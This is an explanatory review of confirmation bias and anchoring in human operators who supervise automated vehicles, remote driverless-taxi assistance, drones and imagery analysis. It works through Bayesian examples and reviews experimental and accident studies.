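# Confirmation bias and anchoring in operators' decisions about automated vehicles and drones

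## What operators of automated vehicles and drones see and decide

People often blame confirmation bias and anchoring when an operator supervising an automated car or a drone makes a bad decision. Confirmation bias means seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds, and so giving contrary evidence less weight than it warrants. Anchoring means making a final judgement that stays too close to the first value or interpretation presented. Operators include drivers, drone pilots, camera operators, video analysts and office workers who send advice to driverless taxis from hundreds of miles away.

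A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to prove that an operator was biased. A drone pilot gets a warning that the engine oil is too hot. The same aircraft gave the same warning last week, and mechanics traced it to a faulty temperature sensor. The pilot remembers this, decides the sensor is wrong again, and keeps flying.

This reasoning could be sound so far. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the odds of a real engine fault were 1 to 99 before the warning. A healthy sensor triggers the warning in 90 percent of real faults and on 1 percent of flights without one, so the warning multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the chance of a fault to just under half. A sensor as bad as last week's also triggers it in 90 percent of real faults, but on 30 percent of flights without one, so the warning multiplies the odds by only 3 and the chance of a fault is about 3 percent. If losing the aircraft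 would cost twenty times as much as abandoning the flight, turning back makes sense only when that chance is above 5 percent. With the bad sensor, the pilot is therefore right to fly on, even if the engine then fails.

Betting that the sensor is wrong becomes a mistake when the evidence changes and the pilot doesn't revise the estimate. For example, mechanics may have replaced the sensor, or a separate gauge may show that oil pressure is falling too. If falling pressure is ten times as likely with a real fault as without one, the chance of a fault rises from 3 percent to about 23 percent, and the pilot should turn back. A pilot who blames the sensor for the pressure drop as well, or who never checks the pressure because the question already seems settled, has given the evidence too little weight. To distinguish either error from a reasonable bet, an investigator has to know what was on the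 screen, what was missing from it, and how long the pilot had to look.

### Supervisory control

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. A human intermittently gives a computer commands and receives feedback from it, while the computer controls the machine from moment to moment. The term comes from management, where a director assigns jobs to subordinates and receives their reports. The supervisor plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result. Bias could affect any of these steps, but monitoring and diagnosis matter most here because that is when the operator either takes a warning seriously or explains it away.

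Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Aviation is the clearest example. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, in *Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Operators' Accuracy and Confidence of Decisions*, describe how airline crews went from flying by feel to checking that the flight systems were working, and argue that this checking becomes much harder when the crew is no longer in the cockpit.

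### Who the operators are

The driver of a partly automated car has the most information. The car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. A typical dashboard display shows whether the system is on, the set speed, and perhaps a drawing of the lanes and vehicles that the software has detected. The driver can also look through the windscreen, check the mirrors, hear the road and feel the brakes. At 65 miles an hour, though, a car covers 29 metres every second, so a stopped lorry 100 metres ahead leaves less than three and a half seconds to notice it, decide what to do and brake. The product's name may not help the driver to stay alert. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a US Senate investigation of driverless-car companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" still requires constant human supervision.

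A safety operator has the same seat, the same view and the same few seconds to act, but works for a company testing a car meant to drive itself and has to take over when the software gets something wrong. Test cars may have extra displays that show what the software has detected or where it plans to go. The safety operator must therefore judge the road and the software at the same time. After the software has detected a long run of pedestrians, the operator can easily believe that it has probably detected the next one too.

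Remote assistants are people who give information or advice from a distance to a driverless vehicle, which continues to drive itself. Seven companies described the job in letters to Senator Markey in February and March 2026. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explained that Aurora's specialists give its driverless trucks extra context when a truck requests it, for instance at an unusual road closure, but cannot drive the trucks. At Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, an agent answers one car's request and then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) puts the number of agents on duty at about 70 for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 cars each. No agent could watch that many cars, and Waymo's agents see a car only when its software sends a request.

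Companies show their assistants different information. Zoox, another taxi operator, wrote in its letter that its tool shows what the driving system sees and hears and what it plans to do next. A Motional car stops, then sends a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and the agent approves the plan or suggests a different path. Motional's agents get exterior camera and sensor data but no images or sound from the cabin. Sometimes the request is only a question. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gives an example from Austin, Texas, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A stopped Waymo car sent an agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"

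A driver approaching a bus from behind has time to watch it before having to make a decision, but a remote assistant first sees the scene when a decision is already needed. The cameras determine what the assistant can see, and the software chooses the question or plan that comes with it. This seems to be a bigger handicap than not hearing the engine.

Waymo wrote in its letter that its agents answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that its cars resolve most requests on their own before an agent replies. Agents may not face a hard deadline. Interiano wrote that if nobody answers an Aurora truck, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. But Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, and Motional tracks how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Measures like these could reward a quick first impression over a second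 look, though neither company has published evidence of whether they do.

Senator Markey's office worried more about transmission delay. The average one-way figures it collected ran from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 500. The office argued that an assistant working from an old picture could give wrong advice. The companies replied that their vehicles stay in control and reject unsafe suggestions. The delay is probably a side issue for the study of bias, because a car doing 35 miles an hour moves less than 5 metres in 300 milliseconds, and the assistant then takes seconds to read the scene. A bigger problem is that all seven companies refused to tell the office how often their assistants step in, so outsiders cannot work out how often the advice is wrong.

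Tesla lets its remote assistants drive the car directly, but only as a last resort and at no more than 10 miles an hour. Assistants may also have work to do after a collision. The NTSB reported that when a Waymo car hit a student pedestrian in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb.

Drone pilots work further from their machine than anyone else who flies. A ground control station for a large drone typically shows a map, flight instruments, camera video and pages of system status. It does not pass on the sound or shaking of the engine. Wheatcroft and colleagues note that pilots on board can use the pitch of the engine as a rough check on its health, and that changes in noise or vibration may point to a malfunction. In the invented episode, a pilot on board might have heard whether the engine was labouring. The drone pilot can only compare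 one readout with another. (A readout is anything the system reports as its finding, from a temperature to a label on a video image.)

How long a drone pilot has to respond to an emergency depends heavily on height. An aircraft that loses its engine at 3,000 metres and sinks at 3 metres a second stays up for nearly 17 minutes, long enough for the pilot to run through a checklist and call an engineer. The pilot of a small drone drifting towards a power line has a second or two. Time pressure therefore doesn't excuse every mistake drone pilots make. In some emergencies they have ample time to look for evidence against their first idea, and it is fair to ask whether they use it.

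Wheatcroft and colleagues tested how well people judge their own decisions in this role. Their 60 participants (video game players, private pilots, professional pilots and a control group with no gaming or piloting experience) each made 21 decisions of varying danger during a simulated civilian cargo flight. As the danger rose, accuracy and confidence both fell. Confidence also became a worse guide to accuracy, except among the gamers. All groups were more confident in decisions to leave the aircraft to its automation than in decisions to intervene manually. Confidence ratings alone can't show whether this reflects a tendency to trust the automation or whether intervening was the harder decision.

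On large military drones, a sensor operator usually works beside the pilot and steers the camera. The video is often good, but it always covers a narrow area. Zooming in on a truck makes the truck clearer but cuts the road, the houses and the other vehicles out of the frame. The crew also cannot hear the people on the ground. Image analysts may watch the same video from another building or another continent and send their conclusions to the crew by voice or text. An analyst studying a recording can replay it many times, but during a live operation may have to identify an object before it goes behind a wall. In either case, the crew receives a word such as "rifle" and is not always told that the analyst had doubts about a few dark pixels.

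### Status, recommendation and veto

Automated systems differ in how much they leave the operator to decide. A status display shows a condition, such as an oil temperature of 130 degrees or an object ahead. A recommendation display shows a suggested response, such as landing at the nearest airfield. Other systems act unless someone stops them in time.

The standard way to grade these arrangements is a ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the form that later writers mostly use, the scale runs as follows:

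1. The human does everything unaided.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the list to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves.
6. The computer carries it out unless the human vetoes it within a set time.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only on request.
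9. The computer acts and informs the human only when its own program calls for it.
10. The computer acts on its own and ignores the human.

A car that suggests a lane change and waits for the driver's confirmation is at level 5. If the same car changes lanes unless the driver cancels, it is at level 6. When the driver is inattentive, the car therefore changes lanes only at level 6. A drone that heads home by itself when it loses its radio link, and reports this once the link returns, is at about level 7.

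The scale fits status displays poorly, because a temperature gauge offers no options but still shapes the decision. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore graded separately how far a system automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A status display that shows "engine fault likely" can then score high on analysis and zero on choosing an action.

Remote assistance only partly fits the scale. Motional's approve-or-change arrangement resembles level 5, except that the car can still reject a plan that the agent has approved. Waymo's yes-or-no prompts reverse the usual roles, since the human gives advice and the software determines whether to use it. An assistant may reasonably expect the car to catch a wrong answer. But if the software gives weight to that answer because its own reading was uncertain, each relies on the other, and a mistake can get past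 both.

The type of display also affects which error an operator is likely to make. Operators have to interpret a status display themselves, and they can do so too quickly by relying on an existing belief, such as that a particular sensor is unreliable. When the display gives a recommendation, operators may start from that answer and not adjust it enough.

### Two practical failures

Confirmation bias and anchoring are blamed for different failures. Confirmation bias is said to make operators discount warnings, as when a drone pilot attributes falling oil pressure to a bad sensor. Anchoring is said to make them accept the first readout uncritically, as when a crew keeps treating an object as a rifle after clearer video should have raised doubts.

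Josten (2026), in *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on ships run from a distance, lists confirmation bias, anchoring and automation bias (using a system's output in place of one's own search for evidence) as biases specific to automated environments, although people show the first two without automation as well. Josten is more cautious about the 2018 collision between the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad and the tanker Sola TS, writing that "one can assume" the bridge team had settled on a wrong picture of the situation and so fell victim to confirmation bias. Records often support no more than an assumption. A pilot who ignores a warning may be holding on to a favoured explanation, may have stopped responding after repeated false alarms, or may never have noticed the light, and the flight log would look the same in each case.

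## Confirmation bias and the discounting of warnings

To tell those pilots apart, an investigator has to examine the three parts of confirmation bias separately: selective search for evidence, biased interpretation of it, and selective memory of it.

In the oil temperature example, the pilot's search is selective if they go through the sensor's fault history but never open the page that shows oil pressure. If they do open that page, see low pressure and blame the same bad wiring, they may be interpreting the reading in a biased way, especially if they would have taken normal pressure as proof that the engine was fine. Their recall is biased if they remember three flights on which the sensor was wrong and forget the one on which it was right.

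Selective search, slanted interpretation and selective memory leave different evidence. A ground station's log may record which pages the pilot opened, and a voice recording may include the pilot explaining the low pressure. For memory, the pilot's own account is often the only evidence. When people blame confirmation bias for a drone strike, as the US Air Force's inspector general did after the Kabul strike of August 2021, they usually seem to mean slanted interpretation.

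Nickerson's widely cited review, *Confirmation bias* (1998), distinguished the bias from deliberate case-building, in which someone such as a lawyer knowingly presents only one side. People with confirmation bias select evidence without noticing, and Nickerson found that they do so even for beliefs in which they have no personal stake. The bias can therefore affect a drone pilot's belief about a sensor, even though the pilot gains nothing from being right.

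### Wason's rule and the positive test

Research on selective search goes back to an experiment by the English psychologist Peter Wason, described in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. The students proposed other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced the rule once they felt confident they had found it.

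The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A typical student guessed "even numbers going up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, heard that it fitted, and then tried 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit the guess and the real rule, so more tests like them could not have shown the student that the guess was wrong. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have, because it fits the real rule but not the guess. Only six of the 29 students found the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

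In *Confirmation, disconfirmation, and information in hypothesis testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students in Wason's task had used a sensible method in a setting that happened not to suit it. Many people had taken the students' results as proof that we look for confirmation and avoid refutation. The students' method, which Klayman and Ha called a positive test strategy, was to test a hypothesis by looking at cases where they expected it to hold. It failed because the true rule allowed any increasing set of numbers, including every set of even numbers going up by two, so no positive test could show the students that their guess was wrong.

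Outside the laboratory, a guess usually matches the truth only in part, so a positive test can show that it is wrong. When the condition being looked for is rare, positive tests also find mistakes faster than negative ones. Suppose that in a fleet of 100 engines, five vibrate strongly, five have worn bearings, and three have both. A mechanic thinks that strong vibration identifies the engines with worn bearings. If the mechanic opens an engine that vibrates strongly, there is a 40 percent chance (2 in 5) of finding good bearings and learning that the rule is imperfect. If the mechanic opens a quiet engine, the chance of finding an exception to the rule is about 2 percent (2 in 95).

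Suppose the guess and the truth each cover a share *p* of all cases, and each includes a share *d* of all cases that the other leaves out. A positive test then reveals the mistake with probability *d/p*, and a negative test does so with probability *d/(1 − p)*. The positive test is better whenever *p* is below one half. This will often be true, because engine failures, hidden pedestrians and armed men are all rare in most of what operators watch.

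Looking for what one expects to see is not in itself a bias, and it is a useful test if the result would be different were the belief wrong. A pilot who thinks the engine is sound and checks the oil pressure, expecting it to be normal, is running a good positive test, because a failing engine would probably show low pressure. Looking again at a suspect high temperature reading tells the pilot almost nothing, because either a stuck sensor or a hot engine would produce it.

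### How far a warning should move a belief

To call an operator's interpretation of evidence slanted, one also has to name the rule that the operator broke. The National Research Council's *Cognitive Biases* (2015), a chapter of a report for the US Army on how to assess recruits, describes cognitive biases as thinking that produces errors, or at least departures from a normative rule. It adds that mental shortcuts can also lead to good decisions, sometimes better ones than careful deliberation does. The usual rule for weighing evidence is Bayes' rule, which underlies the oil temperature example in the previous section.

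Take a pilot who is 90 percent sure that a sensor is faulty and the engine sound. The only other possibility is that the engine is failing, which leaves 10 percent. The odds in favour of the faulty sensor are 9 to 1. Now the oil pressure drops, and a drop like this is ten times likelier if the engine is failing. Bayes' rule tells the pilot to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the cue under one explanation divided by the chance of seeing it under the other:

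9 × 1/10 = 0.9, and 0.9 / (1 + 0.9) = 47 percent.

An operator who was 90 percent sure the sensor was faulty should now be only about 47 percent sure.

Suppose the pilot gives the cue only half its weight. Because likelihood ratios multiply, halving the weight means taking the square root of the ratio, which lowers it from 10 to about 3.16. The odds then fall from 9 to about 2.85, and belief in the faulty sensor is still 74 percent. The pilot has noticed the warning and become less confident, and may feel open-minded. But this pilot would need a second, independent cue of the same strength, discounted in the same way, to reach the 47 percent that the first one justified. If the pilot explains away every cue completely, the belief stays at 90 percent however many cues appear.

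Whether the error affects the flight depends on the stakes. A pilot who weighs the cue properly estimates a 53 percent chance that the engine is failing, while a pilot who gives it half weight estimates 26 percent. If losing the drone would cost three times as much as abandoning the flight, a pilot should turn back when the chance of a failing engine is above 33 percent, so the half-weight pilot wrongly flies on. At the twenty-to-one stakes of the earlier example, both estimates are high enough to justify turning back, so the bias doesn't change the decision.

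A pilot can also keep a belief after a warning because the belief was strong at the start. Imagine another pilot who is 99 percent sure that the sensor is faulty, because a mechanic found it broken that morning and had no spare. This pilot gives the pressure drop its full weight, and the odds of a faulty sensor fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, or about 91 percent. To an observer, this pilot looks more stubborn than the one at 74 percent, yet only the pilot at 74 percent misjudged the cue. The 99 percent may be too high if the mechanic was careless, but that error would be due to bad information or overconfidence.

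A third pilot also starts out 90 percent confident in the electrical explanation, but knows that the pressure gauge and the temperature sensor share a circuit, so one electrical fault could upset both. Given this knowledge, the pressure drop is only three times as likely with a failing engine as with an electrical fault, and the pilot's confidence in the electrical explanation should fall to 75 percent. The half-weight pilot ended up at almost the same figure, so an investigator who knew only the pilots' final confidence could not tell the biased pilot from the well-informed one.

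A pilot can reasonably trust a gauge less because of something known about it before the reading appeared. But a pilot who trusts it less because the reading contradicts a current belief counts that belief twice, once as the starting odds and again as a reason to give the reading less weight.

Explanations of disasters often confuse confirmation bias with a reasonable expectation of danger. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its commanding officer mistook the aircraft for an F-14 fighter. The National Research Council calls confirmation bias a "possible contributing cause" and points to the tension in the area and the Iraqi attack on the USS Stark a year earlier, which killed 37 sailors. But those were reasons to start with a higher estimate of danger, and a captain who ignored them would have been negligent. The Defense Department's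 investigation provides better evidence of bias. It found that the ship's data tapes showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending. This was an error in handling evidence, though the investigators also blamed stress.

### Trained operators in simulators

Wason's students were solving a puzzle with nothing at stake, and training might make people better at this kind of reasoning. In *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, Cook and Smallman (2008) tested 27 naval trainee analysts and reservists, whose work is closer to that of the image analysts who support drone crews. They gave the participants a series of cases with balanced evidence for and against a hypothesis. The participants assessed the evidence, selected the items they wanted to use and ranked them by importance. They selected more supporting items than conflicting ones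 and tended to rank the most supportive items highest.

Because the cases were balanced, the researchers knew what an even-handed selection would look like, which accident investigators almost never know. This makes the evidence unusually clean. However, the study tested how people choose items from a prepared set, and an analyst following a truck on live video has to find the items first.

The best-known evidence about memory comes from airline pilots. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used simulated flights to test whether pilots of highly computerised airliners would miss problems that the automation did not report, or follow the automation when it was wrong. Looking back on this study and a 2001 follow-up in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) describes "phantom memory" in pilots who shut down an engine because of a fire that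 did not exist. The pilots justified the shutdown by several other signs of fire that they remembered seeing, but none of those signs had been present.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes what appear to be the same trials in more detail. The pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine when the false fire message appeared. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. Phantom memory might explain why they endorsed a rule they had just broken, since pilots who falsely remembered other signs would believe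 they had followed it.

These pilots, however, believed a false warning rather than discounting one, and their memories then came to match it. A memory collected after the flight cannot show why a pilot shut down the engine, because it may have formed only when somebody asked for reasons. Mosier's account gives no figure for how many pilots misremembered. The result probably matters most to accident investigators, who should expect an honest operator to describe things on the screen that were never there.

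In the same experiment, Mosier and colleagues also tested whether holding pilots accountable for their performance made them check the automation more carefully. They found no significant effect. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Mosier's 2009 article mentions the finding about pilots who felt accountable but not the lack of a significant effect from holding them accountable.

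That article also summarises a 2007 experiment in which pilots took longer over their diagnosis when indicators contradicted one another, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that pilots routinely protect their first diagnosis. When they had to hurry, though, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and diagnosed less accurately. If the same holds for drone crews, the pilot with 17 minutes of gliding time should search much more thoroughly than the one with two seconds.

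### Five nuclear crews

A study of nuclear control rooms comes closer to what the drone pilot did with the oil pressure. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, reviewed recordings that other researchers had made in 2014 for a different purpose. Five crews of three to five licensed operators had worked through two emergencies in a reactor simulator at Halden in Norway. An expert with long experience of running plants and training operators had scored each crew from 1 to 5 on the critical tasks. Andersen and colleagues looked for two signs of confirmation bias: sticking to an early hypothesis, and searching only where there might be evidence to support it.

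In the first emergency, two of the plant's three steam generators leaked. Generator 2 developed a small leak after 12 minutes. Generator 3 began to leak after 20 minutes, and the leak got worse until a tube had ruptured completely at 40 minutes. The crew had to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive material into the air. But the radiation readings at generator 2 could also be explained by what operators call "shine", which is radiation from a large rupture showing up on nearby instruments.

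Two crews realized that both generators were damaged. Crew 5 spoke of a ruptured "generator or generators", asked for information about generator 2 and made sure it got an answer. It had the highest average score, 4.7. Crew 3 realized this only because a field operator out in the plant, played by the experimenters, called to report radiation in both generators.

The other three crews continued to act as if only one generator was leaking at a time. Crews 1 and 2 sent a field operator to take samples but never followed up. In crew 4, which had the lowest score at 2.7, two members suggested several times that they should test generator 2, but the supervisor believed something else and the crew dropped the idea. Some crews changed their minds about which generator was leaking, first attributing the readings at generator 3 to shine and later those at generator 2, but they still assumed there was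 only one leak.

Shine and a leak would both produce radiation readings at generator 2, and the pressure there stayed steady for long periods. The evidence visible from the control room therefore probably had a likelihood ratio not far from 1, and on its own gave the crews little reason to change their minds. A sample from generator 2 could have separated the two explanations, so the crews failed mostly in how they looked for evidence. Most tellingly, crews 1 and 2 ordered this test and then forgot about it or lost interest.

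Andersen and colleagues also treat the crews' language as a sign of confirmatory search, for instance when crew 1 wanted chemistry staff to "back that up with local sample". This is weak evidence. By Klayman and Ha's argument, a sample is a good test whatever result the crew hopes for, because it could show that the crew is wrong.

Other explanations also fit the recordings. All the crews tried to get local samples before starting the emergency procedures, which did not require a diagnosis, and all but one stopped trying once they had started them. Andersen and colleagues conclude that the procedures may have strengthened the bias, but busy people following their instructions would have behaved the same way without any bias. The simulator also copied a plant in another country. In the second emergency, which involved hidden leaks of reactor coolant, three crews made little or no effort to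 find the leaks, and Andersen and colleagues accept that this might have been the best choice at the crews' home plants.

In that second emergency, searching helped crews find the leaks but did not clearly help with anything else. Crew 2 searched hard and averaged 4.0, while crews 3 and 4 did not search and averaged 2.3 and 2.0, but two of the three marks in each average were for finding the leaks. On the third mark, for cooling the reactor, crews 2 and 3 both scored 4, and crew 5, which had also searched, scored 1.

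The study had only five crews and no comparison group. Andersen coded the behaviour, and there is no mention of a second coder. The paper's text and tables give different numbers of people per crew. Andersen and colleagues reasonably call their findings exploratory. Neither this study nor the airline experiments involved drones. The crews also worked in one room with printed procedures and had two hours, which is very different from a remote assistant answering a prompt in seconds.

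### Unseen, explained away or rightly dismissed

The definition also has to handle cases in which the operator never saw the warning signal. If the pressure page was hidden behind another window, or the operator was busy on the radio, the cause is poor design or inattention. If the operator left the page closed because the question already seemed settled, it is selective search. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether the same operator would have opened the page if they had believed the engine was failing.

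Skitka makes a similar distinction in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People who follow a wrong instruction from a computer may have cut their search short, or they may have noticed the contrary readings and discounted them. Records of where people look can help distinguish the two, but even a perfect record would not show why they looked there. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a study in which a researcher fed student pilots false satellite positions in a simulator, watched their eyes and timed with a stopwatch how long they looked at different instruments. The researcher also coded their actions for signs of confirmation bias and anchoring, but the paper treats those codes as exploratory because nobody had validated them as measures of bias.

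The standard example of confirmation bias is an operator who saw a cue and explained it away, but a good diagnostician also explains away misleading symptoms. Asking what else the explanation predicts helps to distinguish the two. If bad wiring made the oil pressure look low, other readouts on the same circuit should look odd too. A pilot who checks them is testing the explanation. A pilot who finds them normal and then supposes that the pressure gauge has failed by itself is assuming two separate faults at once. If each occurs on 1 flight in 100 and they are unrelated, both occur together on 1 in 10,000. Repeated excuses of this kind are much better evidence of bias than a single one.

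The operator may also have been right to dismiss the cue, like the pilot in the oil temperature example whose sensor often raised false alarms. The outcome does not show whether the reasoning was sound, although hindsight bias makes it seem to. In the 90 percent example, the sensor is faulty on 47 of every 100 flights where the pressure drops. On those flights, the pilot who gave the cue half its weight lands safely and appears to have shown good judgement, despite making the same error as on the other 53. Investigators will hear about few of the 47, because a safe landing rarely leads to an inquiry.

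## Anchoring on the first reading

Confirmation bias needs an existing belief, but anchoring can begin with a number that the operator has no reason to believe. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the standard description of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. In their best-known demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65.

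The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes "adjustment from an anchor" as a shortcut used in numerical prediction when a person has a relevant value to start from. It calls such shortcuts economical and usually effective. A drone pilot who estimates altitude by remembering the figure from a minute ago and subtracting something for the descent is adjusting from an anchor. The estimate will often be about right, but it is biased when the pilot adjusts too little.

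### Why the first number sticks

Psychologists have two main explanations for anchoring. In the older one, people start at the anchor and move away from it until they reach a value that seems plausible. Suppose a range readout shows a truck at 600 metres and the operator suspects that this is too far. The operator considers 550, which still seems too far, then settles on 500, which could be right. A second operator, whose readout shows the same truck at 200 metres, works upwards and stops at 340. Both might have found any distance between 340 and 500 plausible, but each stopped at the end of that range closer to their own readout.

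The second explanation, which other psychologists developed in the 1990s, is that the anchor changes which facts come to mind. An operator wondering whether the truck could be 600 metres away notices that it looks small and that haze blurs its outline, while one wondering about 200 metres notices that the wheels are visible. When each then estimates the distance, the facts that fit the anchor are the easiest to recall.

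The explanations imply different remedies. If people stop adjusting too early, more time and effort should bring them closer to the truth. If they have gathered a one-sided set of facts, reviewing those facts for longer will help little, and they need reasons why the first number might be wrong. Both processes may well occur. Adjustment seems to fit the pilot who knows that the altitude from a minute ago is out of date, while selective recall seems to fit the operator who considers the readout a possible answer.

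Even an implausible anchor can affect an estimate. Asking people whether Gandhi lived to be 140 affects their estimates of his age at death, although moderate anchors seem to have a larger effect than extreme ones. A readout that puts a nearby truck at 9,000 metres may therefore do less harm than one that is wrong by a believable amount.

### The anchoring index

To measure anchoring, researchers give different people different anchors for the same quantity. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman had a calibration group estimate quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors. New participants judged whether the true value was above or below an anchor before giving their own estimate. *What have I just done?*, a later paper on anchoring, cites their question about the length of the Mississippi.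 People asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates than people asked about 70 miles.

The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' average estimates, divided by the difference between their anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did.

Take an invented case in which two groups of operators look at the same object on video. One group first sees a range readout of 200 metres and the other sees 600. Their average estimates are 340 and 500 metres:

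(500 − 340) / (600 − 200) = 160 / 400 = 0.4.

The readouts were 400 metres apart, and the estimates differed by 40 percent of that. In the wheel of fortune experiment, the numbers on the wheel were 55 points apart and the median estimates differed by 20 points, or about 36 percent.

If both anchors have equal weight, the index can also be used to calculate *x*, the estimate operators would have given without a readout. Each group's estimate is then 0.6 times *x* plus 0.4 times its anchor. For the low group, 340 = 0.6*x* + 80, so *x* is about 433 metres, and the high group gives the same answer. A third group that sees no readout can check this. If its average were 350 metres, the low readout would have had hardly any effect, and the high one would have caused nearly all the difference between the first two groups.

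A comparison between groups also removes errors that all the operators share. Tversky and Kahneman note that people tend to overestimate distance when visibility is poor, because they take blurred outlines as a sign of distance. An operator who overestimates a range in haze may therefore have anchored on a high readout or may have been misled by the haze. When two groups see the same hazy picture and only the readout differs, the haze can't explain a difference between their estimates.

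An index above zero shows that the reading influenced the operator, but that influence is not always an error. A rangefinder's reading is usually informative about range, unlike a wheel of fortune's number in a question about the United Nations. Suppose an operator's own estimates are typically off by 100 metres and the rangefinder's by 50, and the two err independently. The most accurate blend weights each source by the inverse of its squared error, which gives the rangefinder a weight of 0.8. An operator who gives it 0.4 is trusting it too little. If the typical errors are reversed, the right weight is 0.2 and the same operator is anchored. A researcher therefore has to know how accurate the readout normally is before calling its influence a bias.

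### A number, a label and a reputation

People who write about operators use "anchoring" in three senses. The range readout is an anchor in the original sense, because the operator starts from the value it shows and makes an estimate on the same scale.

An operator can also anchor on a first interpretation, such as "that is the suspect's car". This stretches the original definition of anchoring, which is adjusting too little from a starting value, because the car either is the suspect's or isn't. The definition fits better if the operator's belief is treated as a probability. For example, a crew that begins 80 percent sure and should end at 50 percent, but stops at 67, has adjusted too little. Crews seldom state such figures, so an investigator usually has to infer them from what the crew said and did.

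In the remaining use, the anchor is a first impression of how reliable the system is. A safety operator whose test car brakes perfectly for a week may keep trusting it after it begins to miss pedestrians. Psychologists also call this a primacy effect, meaning that early experience counts for more than later experience of equal value. It meets the 1974 definition only loosely, even when a researcher asks for the final judgement as a percentage, because nobody gave the operator a starting number and the week of good braking was real evidence.

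Decades of experiments on numerical estimates support the claim that a wrong range readout will pull an operator's estimate towards it, but they give much weaker support to the claim that a crew misidentified a car because someone labelled it too early.

### How a first label survives

Confirmation bias can make an operator's first interpretation persist. Suppose an analyst tells a drone crew that a white car belongs to a suspect. The camera operator zooms in on the car, so a second white car at the junction is no longer in the frame. When the driver gets out carrying something long, the crew discusses what kind of weapon it is. The analyst's label anchored the crew's belief that the car was the suspect's, and selective search and biased interpretation kept them confident in it.

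An investigator cannot tell from a single piece of contrary evidence whether the crew adjusted too little or was protecting its belief. Say the crew is 80 percent sure that a driver is hostile, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then sees children get out of the car. If that sight is four times as likely with an innocent driver, the odds should drop to even. A crew that gives the cue half its weight, in the sense used in the previous section, ends at 2 to 1, or 67 percent, which either error could produce.

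Evidence in favour of the belief helps distinguish anchoring from confirmation bias. Suppose the car instead turns into the street where the suspect lives, which is four times as likely if the label is right as if it is wrong. The odds should rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A crew that adjusts too little from any starting point will also underuse this cue and stop at 8 to 1, or 89 percent. A crew with confirmation bias will give it full weight or more. The test is therefore whether the crew adjusts too little to evidence in both directions or only to evidence against its belief.

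People are often slow to revise their judgements in either direction, even when they have no favourite answer. Tversky and Kahneman discuss an urn in which two-thirds of the balls are one colour and one-third another. If 20 draws give 12 red balls and 8 white, the odds that the urn is mostly red are 16 to 1. People's estimates in such problems are usually far less extreme than the correct ones, a tendency psychologists call conservatism. A crew that revises too little may be showing this same tendency rather than defending its first reading.

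Anchoring is harder to tell apart from confirmation bias if the selective-recall explanation is right. Recalling facts that fit a starting value is very close to the biased memory that counts as confirmation bias. The two still differ in that people can anchor on a number they know to be random. This difference helps researchers separate them in the laboratory, but it rarely helps an accident investigator, because a crew usually has some reason to believe the first label it hears.

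### Image analysts

Image analysts are probably the people most exposed to first labels, because they often start with somebody else's account of what a picture shows. Zelnio and Fendley, in research linked to the US Air Force, named confirmation bias and anchoring as the dominant biases in object identification. It makes sense that the two would occur together in this work, since an early label gives the analyst a starting point and a long stretch of unclear video is then easy to interpret to fit it. However, ranking biases by importance requires a way to tell which one caused a given mistake.

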